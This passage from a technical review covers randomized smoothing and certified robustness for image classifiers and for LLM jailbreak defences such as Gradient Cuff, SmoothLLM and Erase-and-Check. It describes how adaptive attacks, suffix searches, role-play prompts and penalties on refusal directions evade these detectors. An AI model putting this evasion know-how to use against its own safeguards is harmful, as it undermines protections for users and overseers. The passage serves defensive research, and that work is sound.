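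The difference between the two kinds of guarantee matters most when an attacker can choose the target. If someone attacked 10,000 typical images, up to 500 could be approved with the wrong class, and these could all belong to one rare category. An attacker who knows which images the test gets wrong can concentrate on those. Ordinary smoothing limits the risk to 0.1% for any image the attacker chooses.

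Park and colleagues train a second network to predict, from the clean image, what share of its noisy copies would get each class. Because this prediction may be too high, they compare predictions with real noise votes on a separate set of images to find a correction large enough for nearly all of them. They subtract this correction from every new prediction before computing the radius. If the network predicts 97% and the correction is 3 points, the radius is 1.55σ instead of 1.88σ. The correction also limits how large the radius can be. With a correction of 1 point, the maximum is 2.33σ.

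The method's certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that of ordinary sampling, and it needed one run of the network instead of up to 10,000. Training the second network requires collecting noise votes on many images first, so the method saves time overall only after about 100,000 uses.

Its guarantee is also an average over images from the same source as those used to find the correction, which excludes images an attacker has already altered. The second network receives the image without noise, so it may have adversarial examples of its own. An attacker could look for a change that makes it predict a high share for the wrong class. Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid this problem because their 5% limit also applies to altered inputs.

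### A shortcut that loses the guarantee

Lin and colleagues try to avoid both sampling the network repeatedly and training it with noise. They assume that the network's internal features change linearly around the image, so they can calculate how noise would spread the logits. They turn this spread into a distribution over class probabilities, draw 100,000 samples from it and count how often the top class wins. They then put the count into the usual formula for the radius.

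Drawing these samples is fast because it doesn't involve running the network. Computing a certificate on CIFAR-10 took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

But the count applies to the approximation, while the smoothing theorem requires a lower bound on the real vote. The researchers prove that one step of the approximation is accurate when the logits vary little, but they do not subtract any approximation error from the count. Their linear formula also assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise is more than a hundred times as long as a change that fools an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on almost every image.

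Their own results show that the approximation can be far from the vote. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the approximation certified the right class for 85.4% of images at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1.0. When real noisy copies were counted, the right class won a majority for only 8.4% of images. Most of these certificates therefore can't hold for the smoothed classifier. They can't hold for the base network either if it is as easy to fool as Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network.

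## The same tests on text and on language models' refusals

Gaussian noise suits images because a pixel value can change by any amount, however small. Text consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so the smallest change is to replace, add or remove a character or a token. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that the noise used in randomized smoothing is therefore ill-defined for tokens.

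A single small step can also change the right answer. Turning "now" into "not" alters one letter and can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Researchers therefore have to choose a distance, and each choice makes different texts close:

- *Edit distance* counts the characters or tokens that one has to insert, delete or replace.
- *Perturbation rate*, which *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) describes as a common measure for word-level attacks, is the share of words changed.
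- Synonym rules allow any number of swaps, but only between words with similar meanings.
- Embedding distance uses the *embedding*, the list of numbers with which a language model represents each token.

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) describes character flips and synonym swaps as heuristics for limiting the change in meaning. Perturbing embeddings instead makes arbitrarily small steps possible again, but almost every point in the embedding space lies between tokens and corresponds to no text.

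The nearest error is also harder to find in text. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), gradient methods are less effective in a discrete space, and attacks written by hand still outperformed automated ones. A failed automated attack on text is therefore weaker evidence that the decision boundary is far away than the same failure would be for an image.

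### Refusal as a two-class decision

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get an answer anyway. If we sort a model's responses into refusals and answers, the model acts as a two-class classifier of prompts. But it generates its responses partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt one time and answer it the next. The decision boundary is where the model is equally likely to refuse or answer.

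Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, define the *refusal loss* of a prompt x as

φ(x) = 1 − p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the model refuses. They estimate it by generating N responses and counting those with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If three of ten responses are refusals, the estimated loss is 0.7.

The detector Gradient Cuff first rejects any prompt with an estimated loss below 0.5, which means that more than half of the sampled responses are refusals. This step misses most prompts that the model refuses only occasionally. If the model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, the chance that more than half of ten responses are refusals is only about 5%.

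### Estimating the slope with noise

Gradient Cuff's second step tests how the refusal loss changes around the prompt. The detector cannot calculate the gradient directly, because generating text and checking it for phrases are not smooth operations. Instead, it draws P random Gaussian directions u₁, …, u_P and adds a small multiple μ of each to the embedding of every token in the prompt. It generates N responses to each altered prompt and computes

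g = average over i of [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) ÷ μ] × uᵢ,

where f is the estimated refusal loss. (The paper prints a sum, but its reported values fit an average.) The detector rejects the prompt if g is longer than a threshold set on ordinary prompts. Hu and colleagues use μ = 0.02 and N = P = 10, so checking one prompt takes up to 110 responses.

They chose this test after plotting the refusal loss along two random directions and finding that it was steeper around jailbreaks than around ordinary prompts. One possible reason is that jailbreaks, like attacked images, end up only just past the decision boundary. If the attacker stops as soon as the model answers, noise can restore the refusal, while an ordinary question is usually far from being refused.

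The length of g measures stability under noise more than slope. Both models tested, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, represent each token with 4,096 numbers. Ten random directions in that many dimensions are almost at right angles, so the length of g is about 1,012 times the root-mean-square change in the estimated loss. For LLaMA-2, the median length for one kind of jailbreak was 1,013, which is close to the maximum. The model must have answered the original prompt all ten times and refused in nearly every response to the noisy copies.

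By the same calculation, LLaMA-2's threshold of 429 corresponds to a change of 0.42 in the loss, and Vicuna's threshold of 131 to a change of 0.13. Even a flat surface can exceed Vicuna's threshold. If Vicuna refuses a prompt 20% of the time with or without noise, chance differences between sets of ten responses typically give a length of about 180. The second step therefore also catches prompts that the model refuses occasionally, which helps detection but doesn't show that the surface is steep.

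### Detection and false alarms

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 100 harmful requests, each disguised by six kinds of jailbreak, and on 100 ordinary prompts from a public chatbot site.

| Model | Steps used | Jailbreaks refused | Ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | First only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| LLaMA-2 | Both | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna | First only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna | Both | 74.3% | 3.4% |

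The second step greatly increases detection, especially on Vicuna, and slightly increases false alarms. However, these detection rates include prompts that passed both steps but that the model then refused by itself. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separately measures attacks that get past a detector and attacks that also obtain a harmful response. Without any detector, Vicuna refused about 23% of the jailbreaks. Gradient Cuff reduced the share that succeeded from 76.7% to 25.7%, so it stopped about two thirds of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded.

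Detection rates on Vicuna ranged from 49% for prompts that an automated search had reworded into fluent text to 100% for encoded requests. The ordinary prompts were also an easy test for false alarms. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that harmless prompts with alarming words can trigger detectors, for example when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. But they rate Gradient Cuff as robust to such prompts.

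### Adaptive attacks on refusal detectors

Hu and colleagues also adapted three attacks to Gradient Cuff. The most successful uses a second language model to keep rewriting the prompt. It cut the refusal rate on Vicuna from 69% to 36% but made no difference on LLaMA-2.

Another attack searches for a suffix, a string of characters added to the end of the request. The adaptive version looks for one that works both with and without noise. On Vicuna, it reduced the median length of g from 876 to 636, still far above the threshold of 131, and the refusal rate barely changed. Hu and colleagues explain that this search has more trouble converging than the ordinary one. A better search might still find a suffix that works despite the noise, as attackers found changes to images that do.

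Zhang and colleagues attacked four detectors that use a model's internal signals, with full knowledge of each. One of them measures how closely the model's hidden states align with a direction associated with refusal. The attack added a penalty on that similarity, and the detector then caught almost nothing. Attacks both evaded it and obtained a harmful response 78% of the time on LLaMA-2 and 90% on Vicuna. The test is from 2026, but both models date from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

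*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises researchers for no longer testing most jailbreak defences against strong adaptive attacks, and for often reusing fixed sets of old prompts instead. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites the earlier paper's finding that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve published defences.

### Voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts the noise vote to defend against jailbreaks. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes a share of the characters in each at random, and generates a response to every copy. It then returns one of the responses that agrees with the majority on whether to comply.

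Machine-searched suffixes are fragile, so a defence can disrupt them by randomly replacing characters in several copies of the prompt and taking a vote over the model's responses. Without the defence, the suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about 51% on LLaMA-2. Two copies with 10% of characters replaced cut these rates to 13.9% and 3.1%, and more than six copies cut both below 1%. The defence was less effective against prompts rewritten by another language model, where it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

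Changing characters also damages ordinary prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, LLaMA-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The changes can damage harmful prompts too. Hu and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 refused less often with SmoothLLM than with Gradient Cuff. Yet when GPT-4 judged whether the responses were harmful, attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against SmoothLLM and 2.8% against Gradient Cuff. They explain that the altered prompts had often lost their harmful meaning, so the model's answers were harmless.

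SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k-unstable* if the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. Counting then gives the chance that one copy defeats the attack, and the binomial formula gives the chance that at least half of the N copies do.

In their typical LLaMA-2 prompt, the suffix makes up 95 of 168 characters. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 8, a single copy defeats the attack about 78% of the time and a vote of ten does so about 99% of the time. If k is 12, a single copy defeats it only about 9% of the time and the vote almost never does. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it can make the defence worse when a single copy usually fails.

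Nobody can know k for an attack that doesn't exist yet, whereas the smoothing theorem for images covers every change within its radius. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes SmoothLLM's condition by allowing the attack to succeed on a few altered copies, but it still assumes that the attack is fragile and that the attacker can't adapt to the altered copies. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack and found it no stronger than the ordinary one, but they optimised it against a smooth substitute for their defence before transferring it to the defence itself.

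### Fluent prompts on newer models

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested several votes on six open-weight models with 100 fluent jailbreaks, collected mostly from public sources. Gemma 4, OLMo-3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100 with or without the votes. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that succeeded on the other three models and the mean over all six.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Vote over rewrites | Vote after masking and refilling words |
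|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Mean of six | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 10.7% |

SmoothLLM did not help on average. A role-play scenario keeps its meaning when a few characters change, so the noise has no short, fragile part to break. The vote over rewrites, from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), paraphrases or summarises the prompt in ways meant to preserve its meaning. A role-play attack depends on that meaning, so it can survive the rewriting.

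Pratap and colleagues conclude that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe, but chance could explain the rise from 24% to 38%. The p-value is about 0.03, and they compared 30 combinations of model and defence without correcting for the number of comparisons. The prompts were not adapted to any defence, and adaptive ones could do more damage. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) claims that its two-stage version of smoothing also works against adaptive attacks, but other researchers would need to confirm this.

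### Guarantees for edits

A vote over noisy copies can give a guarantee for text if the noise matches the changes an attacker may make. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies text classifiers against a limited number of edits by deleting each token with a fixed probability.

The reasoning is simplest for insertions. Suppose the attacker inserts r tokens and each token is deleted with probability q. All r inserted tokens disappear from a share qʳ of the copies, leaving ordinary noisy copies of the original text. If the original class had a share p of the votes, it keeps at least p × qʳ. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.99, six insertions leave it at least 52.6% of the votes, so they can't change the result. Seven leave it at least 47.4%, which is too low for a guarantee.

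Like the smoothing theorem, this argument holds for any network. It also has a similar drawback, because the network has to classify the text from about a tenth of its words, and the deleted words may include a "not" that determines the right answer.

Other methods use noise suited to other kinds of change. *SAFER* (2020) takes a vote over copies of the text with random word substitutions, and *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words and replaces them with similar ones. *Text-CRS* (2023) gives separate guarantees for four kinds of word-level change. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, where the original theorem applies. The guarantee then covers a word swap only if the distance between the two words' embeddings is within the certified radius.

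Erase-and-Check, a defence for language models, deletes tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt, up to a set limit, and runs a harm filter on each shortened version. If an attacker has added a suffix no longer than that limit, one version is the original harmful request. The defence therefore detects such attacks at least as often as the filter detects plain harmful requests. Pratap and colleagues report that its two filters detected 92% and 99% of those plain requests.

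This guarantee does not limit false alarms. Hu and colleagues tested a version of the defence that also covers insertions elsewhere in the prompt, using each model as its own filter. It rejected 99% of ordinary prompts with LLaMA-2 and 86% with Vicuna.

### Close directions inside a language model

Measurements of distance and direction carry over best to a model's internal numbers, which can change by any amount. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports attacks that use gradients to change a prompt's embeddings directly. Without restrictions on the attacker, these attacks succeeded almost every time against every defence compared. The altered embeddings had nearly the same length and direction as the originals, so the decision boundary is close to the input in this space, as it is for images.

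Under one restriction, the attacker could change only some of the values in each token's embedding, for example 112 of 3,584. If those values behaved like a random subspace near a flat boundary, then by the square-root law the necessary change would be about 5.7 times longer. But an attacker who can only type text has to jump from token to token, so neither this law nor the small distance in embedding space shows how many words that attacker must change.

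Researchers have also found several directions in a model's *activations*, the values it computes between input and output, that control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction affects refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes directions for eleven kinds of refusal, and most pairs are about 53° to 66° apart. The cones in the 2025 paper resemble adversarial subspaces, but using them to switch refusal on or off requires access to the model's activations, and a direction in the activations doesn't necessarily correspond to any prompt.

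Local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how data spread out around a point, can also be applied to prompts. In *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), it averaged 19.5 for whole adversarial prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones, but computing it word by word did not separate the two groups. As with images, a high value is a sign that an input is unusual, but it does not locate the decision boundary.
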